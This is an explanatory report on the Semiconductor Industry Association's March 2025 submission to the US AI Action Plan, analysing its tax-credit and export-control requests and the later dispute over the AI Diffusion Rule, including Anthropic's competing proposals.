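# The Semiconductor Industry Association's March 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan

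## The request for comments and US chip policy in early 2025

On March 14, 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade group, advised the White House on what to put in a national plan for artificial intelligence. Its 15-page filing (the March submission) asked chiefly for larger tax credits for chip work in the United States and narrower restrictions on chip sales abroad (SIA, 2025). The filing was one of more than 10,000 responses to a public request for comments. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025.

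### The request for information

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. Three days later he ordered an AI Action Plan in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". His assistant for science and technology, his "AI and Crypto Czar" and his National Security Advisor were to lead the work.

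The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on OSTP's behalf in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on February 6 (90 Fed. Reg. 9088). Anyone could respond through March 15, with one submission of at most 15 pages per person or institution. The suggested topics began with "hardware and chips" and ended with "export controls", which together covered SIA's business with the government. OSTP had already said the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements off private companies.

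OSTP put the comments online the following month, as the White House announced in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, had received them. Its official collection, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, contains 10,068 comments, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. Most came from individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments and similar bodies, which is a better measure of how many submissions competed with SIA's for attention.

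One condition of the request makes SIA's influence on the plan hard to trace. Every respondent had to include a standard statement approving the document for public release and allowing the government to reuse its contents in the Action Plan and related documents "without attribution". SIA printed the statement at the foot of its first page. The government could therefore adopt an SIA proposal without crediting SIA. A passage that resembles SIA's text could also have come from another respondent that asked for the same thing, or from officials who already held the view.

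The effect of public comments is easier to trace for binding regulations than for the Action Plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, also takes public comments on its chip rules. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a study by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that BIS published responses to some of those comments in October 2023 and April 2024. Companies can see from these responses whether their objections changed anything. For the Action Plan, OSTP promised only to take comments into consideration.

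### Whom the association represents

SIA's members account for 99% of US chip industry sales, which came to $264 billion in 2023. In written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, SIA's vice president of government affairs said the group also represents nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms (*Testimony of David Isaacs*, 2025).

The US chip industry includes quite different businesses. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and pay other companies to make them. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments design chips and also run their own factories, called fabs. Equipment makers such as Applied Materials sell the machines used in fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Join SIA* page, which advertises a "Coalition of Competitors", offers charter membership to chip designers and manufacturers with headquarters in the United States. Foreign chip companies with a significant US presence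 and suppliers to the industry each have their own membership class.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Board of Directors* (2025) lists executives from 20 companies, with Sandisk's chief executive as chair and AMD's as vice chair. Nvidia, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments also have seats. Equipment makers and foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung have none.

SIA members have disagreed over policy before. In July 2022, as the Senate prepared to vote on chip subsidies, Stephen Nellis (2022) of Reuters reported in *U.S. chip industry split over CHIPS act benefits to Intel* that several companies were debating whether to oppose the package. The subsidies were for building fabs and the accompanying tax credit was for the tools inside them, so companies that only design chips would get nothing directly. A person at one of the unhappy companies said, "So $30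 billion goes to your direct competitor, and you don't get a penny?" SIA supported the subsidies along with a tax credit for both manufacturing and design, which offered something to each side. Congress left design out of the credit, and SIA was still asking for its inclusion in 2025.

The members have more in common on foreign sales. SIA put the overseas share of US chip revenue at roughly 75% in its March submission, and Isaacs put it at about 70% two months later. Neither document gives a source, but the difference is too small to affect SIA's argument that most of the industry's revenue comes from customers abroad and pays for research and new factories. China accounted for 31% of US chip sales in 2023, or about $82 billion, partly because so much of the world's electronics is assembled there. A trade group whose members rely this much on foreign customers will tend to see an export control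 first as a lost sale, whatever it thinks of the security case.

The sales at risk varied by company. Fortune (2023) reported that Qualcomm earned more than 60% of its 2023 revenue in the China region, Intel about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth. These shares measure exposure to China, not exposure to the controls. Qualcomm's Chinese business was largely components for phone makers such as Xiaomi, and the AI rules were not aimed at those. Equipment makers were more directly exposed to the controls. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that China's share of Applied Materials' revenue had dropped from 45% to 31% in a year, and that the company was warning investors about further controls.

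### Support at home: grants and the tax credit

The case for subsidizing American fabs starts from the fall in the US share of world chipmaking capacity, from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. Isaacs told the Senate that a US fab costs 30–50% more to build and run than one in Asia, and that foreign government incentives directly account for 40–70% of the gap. Both estimates come from a 2020 study that SIA, whose members would benefit from subsidies, produced with the Boston Consulting Group.

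Congress responded with the CHIPS Act of 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *America's Chip Resurgence*, a two-page summary for policymakers, lists the Act's main amounts: $39 billion in grants for chip factories, $13 billion for research, and a 25% tax credit for chip manufacturing. The research money supports bodies such as the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private partnership meant to shorten the path from laboratory to factory.

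Officials decide whether to award a grant. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the process in *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A company applied to the Commerce Department. If the application looked promising, the two sides signed preliminary terms, which did not guarantee an award. Commerce then examined the project in detail and negotiated a final contract. After signing, the company had to spend its own money first and was reimbursed as it reached agreed milestones.

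Commerce opened applications in February 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024. By the end of January 2025, it had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, with expected completion dates as late as 2033. The new administration therefore inherited a large sum that Commerce had promised but not yet paid. Another 12 companies had preliminary terms but no contract, so Commerce did not yet owe them anything.

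The Section 48D credit, formally the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, lets any company that meets conditions set by Congress subtract a fixed percentage of its qualifying investment from its tax bill. The Commerce Department does not choose recipients or negotiate milestones. At the 25% rate in force when SIA wrote, $10 billion of qualifying investment earned a credit of $2.5 billion.

The credit could also be worth more to a company than its grant. Samsung's grant for its Texas fabs was about $4.7 billion, or 12.8% of an expected $37 billion investment. A 25% credit on the same investment would come to about $9.3 billion if all of it qualified.

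The credit's weakness in early 2025 was that it covered only projects that began construction by the end of 2026. That deadline was close for an industry where, as Isaacs testified, a typical fab can take upwards of five years to become fully operational. The grants had a more immediate problem because on March 4, ten days before SIA filed, Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use whatever money was left to reduce debt. He argued that tariffs were a better way to get companies to build in America.

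### Limits abroad: how export licensing works

Export controls bar companies from sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a government license first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and sets the technical thresholds above which an item needs a license for a given destination. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that exporters need a license to sell to.

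An exporter with a controlled product applies for a license to BIS, which reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If the agencies disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and as far as the President. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it. For advanced chips bound for China, officials start from a "presumption of denial" that the applicant must overcome with sufficient evidence, so the license requirement can come close to a ban.

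Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS can also require a license for certain items made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them, even if the items never enter the United States. Without these rules, a company could ship a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan directly to a Chinese buyer without a US license.

Before 2022, BIS mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, above all the telecoms firm Huawei. On October 7, 2022, it imposed controls on whole categories of technology going to China. The controls covered powerful AI accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips built for training and running AI models. They also covered the equipment for making advanced chips. GAO connects the change to a speech the month before, in which the National Security Advisor said that staying a couple of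 generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, soon had products that fit under the new thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the speed at which its restricted A100 and H100 chips exchange data with other GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap, partly by basing its thresholds on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. Slowing data exchange between chips does not lower their TPP, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses. Nvidia then announced another set of chips for China, including the H20, a cut-down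 H100 with fast memory.

Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly, but the controls of 2022 and 2023 had left it largely unrestricted. Chinese firms kept buying it in huge volumes, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory for all of China, tightened the equipment rules, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List.

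The industry had limited say in these rules before they took effect. BIS consulted a technical advisory committee with industry members while drafting the 2022 and 2023 rules, but made them enforceable before the public comment period ended. BIS said advance notice would let buyers stockpile. That is a sensible worry, but the timing meant companies could lose sales before they commented.

Their losses are harder to measure. The August 2025 edition of *U.S. Export Controls and China* puts US exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries. The decline is consistent with the industry's complaint about export controls, but China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two. China also retaliated with restrictions on materials such as gallium and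 germanium and with antitrust actions against American firms, so even members with no controlled products had a reason to care about the next rule.

BIS published its next rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule moved beyond China and its suppliers to a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and capped how much AI computing power most of them could import. SIA filed its submission two months later.

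## What the association asked for in March 2025

SIA's March submission, *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025), filled the 15 pages that OSTP allowed. SIA wrote only five of those pages for the submission, an opening three-page letter and two pages on AI in Appendix B. The other ten pages, Appendix A, reprint SIA's *Winning the Chip Race* (2025), the policy agenda it released in mid-January for the new administration and Congress.

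SIA barely changed the agenda between January and March. It left out the covering letter to Trump and Congress and updated one set of figures: investment went from $450 billion to $540 billion, manufacturing jobs from 50,000 to 68,000, and construction jobs from 80,000 to 122,000. It also added the word "announced" before the investment total, a useful correction because companies can delay or cancel what they announce.

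The agenda presents AI mostly as one of several technologies that need chips. To connect it to an AI plan, SIA used about half of the letter to explain how AI depends on semiconductors. OpenAI used around 10,000 AI accelerators to train the version of ChatGPT it launched in late 2022, SIA wrote, and the largest clusters under construction in early 2025 would use 100,000 or more. AI servers also contain many older kinds of chips, such as power chips and input-output controllers. This point let SIA, whose members are varied, present support for almost any chip company as support for AI.

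### Tax credits and CHIPS money

SIA's most specific requests concerned the Section 48D tax credit. It wanted Congress to extend the credit beyond its end-2026 deadline and widen it to chip design and research by passing the Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) Act. It did not ask for a rate above 25%. The bill it cited had expired with the previous Congress in January, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. SIA also wanted the credit to cover plants that make polysilicon, the purified silicon used in wafers. The Biden administration's final rules had excluded those plants, according to Accounting Today's *U.S. extends 25% chip tax credit*.

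Widening the credit would benefit the design companies that Congress left out in 2022. SIA argued that only 27% of the world's chip design takes place in the United States, a figure from a BIS assessment, and that China lets chip companies deduct 220% of their research costs from taxable income. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, puts the cost of designing a complex 5-nanometer chip at over $540 million and says design costs rose 18-fold between the 65-nanometer and 5-nanometer generations. These figures don't show how much design work a credit would bring to the United States, and SIA offered no estimate.

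Two other tax requests concerned research and intellectual property. SIA wanted companies to be able to deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. The five-year rule doesn't reduce the total deduction, but it raises a company's tax bill in the early years, which matters in an industry that spends about 20% of its revenue on research. SIA also wanted to preserve the deduction for foreign-derived intangible income (FDII), which was due to shrink after 2025. This deduction lowers the tax on foreign earnings from patents and other intellectual property held in the United States. CBO (2024), Congress's budget office, estimated that keeping a group of business tax provisions unchanged, including the FDII deduction, would cost $172 billion over ten years. The main text of CBO's report gives no separate figure for the FDII deduction, and SIA gave none either.

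SIA asked the Commerce Department to pay out CHIPS Act awards efficiently and to speed up talks with companies that had preliminary terms but no contract. It wanted fewer conditions "unrelated to U.S. economic and national security", without saying which ones it meant. It also asked for chip research funding beyond 2026 and for Congress to fund the federal science agencies at already authorized levels, which SIA said were more than $10 billion above actual appropriations.

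SIA did not respond to Trump's call to scrap the Act. The reprinted agenda credits his first administration with conceiving it, but that line was already in the January version. The March submission also doesn't mention tariffs, his preferred alternative. In a statement on February 21, SIA (2025) had called tariffs "a tool in the trade policy toolbox" and urged care in using them.

### Where the figures came from

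SIA had a hand in producing several of its main figures.

| Figure in the March submission | Source SIA gave |
|---|---|
| US fabs cost 25–50% more to build and operate than fabs abroad | 2020 study by SIA and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) |
| US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022 | 2024 study by SIA and BCG |
| Each federal dollar spent on chip research added $16.50 to US GDP | 2020 SIA report |
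| 1.4 million new technical jobs across the economy could go unfilled by the end of 2030 | 2023 study by SIA and Oxford Economics |
| $540 billion in announced private investment | None |
| $8.445 billion cost of extending the tax credit for ten years | Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, through CBO |

The US share fell from 37% to 10% because capacity grew faster in the rest of the world, even though US capacity also grew. SIA took these figures from BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). The earlier *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020) found that US capacity grew about 7% a year from 1990 to 2020, roughly an eightfold increase, while world capacity grew 11% a year. Foreign subsidies contributed to the drop in share, as did the decision of many US companies to concentrate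 on design and pay foreign factories to make their chips.

SIA wrote that "heavy overseas subsidies" had created the 25–50% cost gap, but its 2020 study attributed much of it to labor, utilities and construction. The estimate was also getting old, and BCG later wrote that fab economics had "materially shifted" since its 2020 analysis.

SIA credited manufacturing incentives with "sparking" the $540 billion in investments, though companies would presumably have made some of them anyway. Its job figures, 122,000 in construction and 68,000 permanent, are also higher than an independent estimate. In *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act*, a study for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Hufbauer and Hogan estimated about 93,000 construction jobs and 43,000 permanent ones, according to ABC News' *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production*. They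 put the cost to taxpayers at about $185,000 per job per year, twice the average salary in the industry.

The $8.445 billion figure has the most respectable source, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), but is probably the most misleading. SIA called it the cost of a ten-year extension, but CBO's projections assume that Congress makes expiring tax provisions permanent and count the cost only through 2034. Companies earn the credit when they put a plant or its equipment into service, so a fab begun in 2031 might add nothing to the estimate. The figure is also much smaller than what companies expected from the existing credit. Accounting Today reported that Micron alone anticipated about $11.3 billion for two factories in New York, and that the Peterson Institute put the credit's total cost above $85 billion, against an official forecast of $24 billion. SIA gave no cost for adding chip design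 to the credit. Congress should have expected the full request to cost far more than $8.445 billion.

### How much of the cost gap the credit closes

With a 25% credit, a company pays 75% of the price of whatever qualifies. A US fab therefore costs the company no more than a foreign one if its price is at most 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33 times as high, a construction premium of about 33%.

Suppose a fab costs $10 billion to build abroad. If the same fab costs $12.5 billion in the US, the low end of SIA's range, the 25% credit reduces that to about $9.4 billion, which is less than building abroad. If it costs $15 billion, the high end, the company still pays $11.25 billion. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* reports that Congress raised the rate to 35% later in 2025. At that rate, the $15 billion fab would cost $9.75 billion.

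This calculation overstates the credit's effect, because SIA's 25–50% includes operating costs as well as construction. Varas and colleagues compared the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years, after subtracting government incentives. The credit covers only tangible, depreciable property, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *§48D Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, so it does not directly offset wages or electricity bills.

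By the study's estimates, an advanced logic or memory fab requires about $20 billion in capital spending and costs $30–40 billion in total over ten years, before incentives. A 25% credit on all $20 billion is worth $5 billion, or between an eighth and a sixth of the ten-year cost. By the same formula as before, that offsets a premium of roughly 14–20%, less than the low end of SIA's range.

Grants help with the remainder, and Accounting Today put typical CHIPS grants at 10–15% of project costs. If those costs mean capital spending, a grant and the credit together would offset a ten-year premium of very roughly 20–35%. That might be enough to compete with Taiwan or Singapore, where the study found a gap of 25–30%, but not with China, where it was about 50%. The United States may not need full cost parity, because chip companies also value skilled workers, intellectual property protection and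 closeness to their existing plants, and the study rated the country highly on all of these. The numbers therefore support SIA's claim that subsidies can change where companies build. But the credit alone would often be too small, which helps explain why SIA also wanted to keep the grants.

### Buyers for American chips

SIA wanted the government to help find customers for additional US chip factories. In Appendix B, it asked for more federal spending on AI infrastructure and for purchasing preferences for US-made chips. Its model was Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed in January. The order required companies running frontier AI data centers on federal sites to buy a share of their leading-edge logic chips from US factories where practicable, or to work on qualifying such chips for use. SIA wanted similar provisions to cover memory, analog and older chips too. It added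 that any preference should account for existing US manufacturing capacity. Three days after the submission, SIA (2025) sent the White House budget office separate comments on domestic chips in federal information technology.

SIA also recommended a "multi-vendor requirement" for government purchases of AI systems, so that problems at one supplier could not disable critical infrastructure. It called for interoperable hardware, which would let an agency combine processors, memory and networking from different companies. SIA named no company, but both proposals would probably help AMD more than Nvidia, the market leader. Using several vendors can make a system harder to build and maintain, which SIA didn't discuss.

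Abroad, SIA wanted trade deals that would increase sales of US chips and secure supplies of critical minerals and specialized chemicals. It pointed out that US chip exports fell by nearly 16% from 2022 to 2023, while China had free trade agreements with 26 countries and territories. But worldwide chip sales also fell in 2023, so the drop in exports is weak evidence that trade policy failed. SIA also asked Washington to favor American chips in federal purchasing, which is in some tension with its request to fight foreign governments that discriminate against them.

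The remaining requests would help the industry more generally. SIA asked for more technical training and for immigration rules that make it easier to keep foreign graduates, who earn about 60% of advanced degrees in key fields. It wanted faster federal reviews of new chemicals, exemptions for essential substances that have no substitute yet, and quicker permits for power lines. It also asked the government to address chip companies' concern that AI vendors might train models on the confidential data the companies enter.

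### Narrower export controls

SIA accepted export controls as "important and necessary tools for safeguarding national security", but it complained about their number and how the government wrote them. Officials had promised a "small yard" of protected technologies behind a "high fence", and SIA said the yard had "grown substantially bigger".

SIA wanted each export control to serve a specific security objective, and it wanted other supplier countries to adopt the same restrictions so that foreign competitors could not take the business US companies lost. It asked for easier trade with allies and a full review of past controls, including how far foreign customers had "designed out" US chips by redesigning their products to use someone else's. It also wanted a bigger part in drafting the rules, and asked the Commerce Department to set up a long-delayed industry subcommittee of the President's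 Export Council. Where possible, it wanted companies to have time to adjust before new rules take effect, but it did not say how to keep buyers from stockpiling in the meantime.

SIA came closest to naming the AI Diffusion Rule when it wrote in the letter that "measures that limit the diffusion of American semiconductor and AI technologies" should have transparent licensing, draw on industry advice and disrupt business as little as possible. Otherwise, it said, they might speed up the development of alternatives or make US companies look like unreliable partners. The word "diffusion" makes the allusion fairly clear, but the sentence contains no mention of country tiers or caps on computing power, and no request to repeal anything. SIA saved its detailed objections for its April comments.

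### Computing power without the chips

In the letter's next paragraph, SIA complained that chip hardware had become the "primary – if not singular – target" of recent export control efforts aimed at AI, and of proposals from other companies and think tanks. The footnotes name Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had called for tighter chip controls in its own response to OSTP on March 6, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that had published a memo on microelectronics the day before.

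SIA objected that an organization can use AI computing power without physical access to the chips. A Chinese company barred from importing an accelerator might rent time over the network on the same model of chip in another country's data center. This is remote access, although SIA did not use the term. The chipmaker may have sold the hardware to the data center's owner months earlier and have no way of knowing who is using it, which is why SIA said chip companies cannot control such use.

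SIA was right about remote access but didn't say what should follow from it. It may have meant that hardware controls achieve less than their supporters think, or that cloud companies should bear some of the burden, but it proposed no rule for cloud services. Remote access is a reason to add controls on renting chips, but a much weaker reason to relax controls on selling them, because a renter, unlike an owner, depends on a data center that can cut it off. Sales rules also affect what is available to rent, because they influence where data centers are and who runs them.

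### Lost sales and faster rivals

SIA's main argument against broad controls is that they can damage the lead they are meant to protect. If companies keep spending about 20% of revenue on research, every $1 billion in lost foreign sales cuts research spending by about $200 million. The lost customers buy from foreign competitors, who gain money and experience to develop their next generation of chips.

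This mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect depends partly on whether a company can find other buyers, which SIA did not discuss. A company that can't make enough accelerators to meet demand may lose little, because it can sell a blocked shipment to someone else, while one with few alternative buyers, such as an equipment maker that relied on Chinese fabs, has more to lose.

Supporters of controls can also answer that China was going to build its own chip industry regardless. SIA's own *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020) listed Chinese targets of 40% self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70% by 2025, along with a 2018 project to replace foreign hardware in government and critical infrastructure. The March submission also describes a Chinese state campaign to displace foreign chips, one page after blaming US controls for driving customers away. Both can be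 true, since a ban may persuade Chinese companies to buy local chips they would otherwise have avoided. But controls on chipmaking equipment also make those chips harder to produce. SIA focuses on China's motive to replace American technology and says little about its ability to do so.

SIA offered little evidence for its claim that controls were "causing too many customers around the globe" to turn to non-US suppliers. In its pages on export controls, it gave no figures, named no customers and cited no studies. It also didn't cite BCG's 2020 report on how restricting trade with China could end US leadership in chips.

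Market share data do not obviously support the argument. US companies had held 45–50% of world chip revenue for three decades, according to Varas and colleagues. Less than two months after the March submission, and two and a half years after the October 2022 controls, SIA (2025) told the Commerce Department that the share was 50.7%. The share might have been higher without the controls, and strong sales of AI accelerators could be hiding losses elsewhere. Separating those effects would take the kind of review that SIA asked the government to carry out.

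## The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule and the other submissions, March to May 2025

SIA only alluded to the AI Diffusion Rule in March, but a month later it criticized the rule provision by provision in comments to the Commerce Department. The leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with SIA to different degrees. OpenAI wanted to revise the rule, while Anthropic wanted to keep and tighten it. All three had little time to persuade the new administration, because exporters had to comply from May 15, 2025.

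### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, required a license to send powerful AI accelerators anywhere in the world but exempted many sales. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of accelerators working together for months, so it could influence who trained the models by influencing where companies built such clusters. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the existing controls.

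The AI Diffusion Rule's limits depended mainly on the destination. Companies from 18 places could buy advanced AI chips almost freely: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China, Russia and Iran stayed under the existing strict rules. Every other country fell into a middle tier, so Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen.

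BIS would normally approve licenses for a middle-tier country until the country reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and then refuse them. Analysts usually convert TPP into a number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI accelerator of the time. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the cap at 49,901 H100s, which implies about 15,830 TPP per chip, and the other limits can be converted at the same rate.

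| Who could buy in a middle-tier country | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer placing small orders, without a license | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in the country together | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| One company with "national" validated status | 5.064 billion TPP by 2027 | 320,000 |

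Small orders did not count toward the country cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, said that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were this small, especially those from universities and hospitals.

Data center owners that passed a security review could get validated status. A company with national status had its own allowance in each country, which grew every quarter and also did not count toward the country cap. By 2027, that allowance would be more than six times the basic country cap. Companies based in the United States or the 18 favored places could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centers across the middle tier under a single authorization. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the favored group and at most 7% in any one middle-tier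 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Besides regulating chips, BIS required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of the most advanced closed AI models. It also addressed part of the remote access problem by requiring chip buyers in the favored places to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train such a model. It placed no new restrictions on ordinary use of AI models through apps and programming interfaces.

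### SIA's case against the rule

SIA objected at once. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its chief executive, John Neuffer, said the government was rushing out a major policy change days before a presidential transition and "without any meaningful input from industry". He warned that the change could hand strategic markets to competitors. But the White House said the rule followed ten months of engagement with industry representatives, members of Congress and allies. Officials may well have met companies without showing them a draft. By April, SIA was making the narrower complaint that there had been no "formal industry consultation".

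On April 15, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed 11 pages of comments on the AI Diffusion Rule with BIS. It filed a month before the deadline because the comment period ended on the day exporters had to start complying, which would have left officials no time to act on late comments. SIA called for a "significant rethink" of the rule. It wanted any replacement to be simple to follow and enforce, and to take account of whether buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere.

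SIA's simplest objection was that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. A cap of 50,000 H100s allows about one chip for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. This makes little sense as a way of sharing out computing power, but BIS wanted to keep any middle-tier country from assembling enough accelerators to train a frontier model, which takes the same number in a small country as in a large one. Indian companies could also apply for national status, which came with a separate allowance for each company. SIA's comments didn't discuss this option, and the omission made the limits on a country like India look tighter than they were.

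The same omission weakens SIA's warning that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap and shut out its competitors. A company able to buy 50,000 H100s for one country was an obvious candidate for validated status, and BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward the country cap. The risk therefore came mainly from large companies that lacked the status or were still waiting for it. SIA also expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed. BIS had already addressed some of this by requiring a firm purchase order with each application and generally limiting licenses to one year.

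SIA made a better point about competition, that universal status would favor a few large cloud providers. Companies had to meet 19 requirements, according to CSIS, and the biggest providers already had many of the necessary systems. Even a large company could exceed the 7% limit, and CSIS expected Oracle to do so with its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

Malaysia also shows why BIS was worried. CSIS reported that Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of it. American companies stood to lose business there, but some of that business was supplying computing power to a Chinese company.

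SIA also wanted BIS to use its existing country groups instead of creating new tiers, and said that "more than twenty NATO allies" were "inexplicably" in the middle tier. The correct number was 19. Of NATO's 31 members besides the United States, 12 were in the favored group and none were among the barred countries listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The miscount hardly affects the argument, since the 19 included Poland and the Baltic states, which CSIS expected to feel "bitterly" slighted. BIS had said it chose the favored places for their safeguards against diversion and their AI industries, but it didn't explain why it excluded each of the others.

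### Counting the same chip three times

SIA's most technical objection concerned chips that cross several borders during manufacturing. One country may process the silicon wafer, another may cut and package the chips, and a third may test them. Under a separate BIS rule published in January 2025, manufacturers had to presume that wafers made with advanced processes were for AI data centers unless they could show otherwise. SIA feared that BIS would count the same computing power against the cap of each country the wafers passed through. In an annex, it gave the example of a hypothetical shipment of 0.9 million TPP that added up to 2.7 million across countries.

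The triple counting in the example could occur only where a BIS exception didn't apply, and SIA did not identify such a case in the annex. The exception covered private companies that develop, produce or store these chips outside the barred countries, and BIS said that shipments under it "do not count toward country caps". Chips that had moved elsewhere would also stop counting, and Taiwan and South Korea, where much advanced chipmaking takes place, were in the favored group and had no cap.

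SIA found real gaps in the exception, which did not cover maintenance, repair or refurbishment, so a company that sent accelerators abroad for repair might need a license. Some factories also faced a requirement they couldn't meet. BIS wanted a chip's TPP on the license application, but a factory had no way to calculate it without the designer's specifications, and it could not rely on those if the designer was not on a BIS-approved list.

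SIA also complained that the caps ignored one-for-one replacements. BIS had said that failed chips would no longer count toward a cap, but also that it would measure progress toward the cap by adding up the chips it had licensed. It's unclear how a country that had reached its cap would have replaced a broken accelerator.

### Newer chips and foreign alternatives

SIA argued that rapid progress had already made the small-order limit outdated. Some of its members had seen the TPP of their products rise nearly fourfold in two years. CSIS calculated that a cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300. These would provide the same computing power, but a country's allowance would shrink relative to what American companies were using. BIS wanted the middle tier to stay behind the frontier. The allowance for companies with national status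 rose over time, to stay about 12 months behind the leaders. The country cap, however, was fixed for three years, so SIA's criticism seems fair when applied to it.

BIS had claimed that the rule would address only the "starkest risks" at the frontier and leave most AI technology alone. SIA called this "simply incorrect" and said the rule also affected older chips used in gaming, education and agriculture. The disagreement was partly about paperwork. BIS had widened an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so sellers could usually export a powerful gaming chip to a middle-tier country without a license, but they still had to establish that the exception applied.

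SIA's broader prediction, also made in its March submission, was that customers facing limits on American chips would turn to other suppliers. As evidence that rivals were ready, it cited news stories about Alibaba's overseas cloud business and a new Huawei data center in Egypt. The Huawei story appeared eight months before the rule, so it shows competition that already existed. CSIS thought Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was at least one to two generations behind. In the longer term, CSIS had a worry closer to SIA's, that middle-tier countries that resented depending on Washington might build cheaper AI systems around open models, many of them Chinese.

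SIA also repeated, almost word for word, its March complaint that export controls on AI had mainly targeted chip hardware. That was an odd criticism of this rule, which also covered model weights and some rented computing power.

### Anthropic's case for the rule

In its March 6 submission to OSTP, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to restrict the H20, Nvidia's cut-down chip for China. Anthropic wrote that the H20 was weaker than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text. Models generate large amounts of text during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which they improve by trying tasks and receiving feedback. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that the H20 fell below the performance threshold and didn't count toward the AI Diffusion Rule's caps.

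In the same submission, Anthropic asked for a lower limit on small orders because smugglers could stay just under the existing one of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million by its estimate. About 30 shell companies, each buying the maximum and hiding any common owner, could import as many H100s in a year as a whole country's three-year cap allowed. Anthropic also wanted more money for BIS enforcement. It proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign agreements with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. The agreements would require them to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

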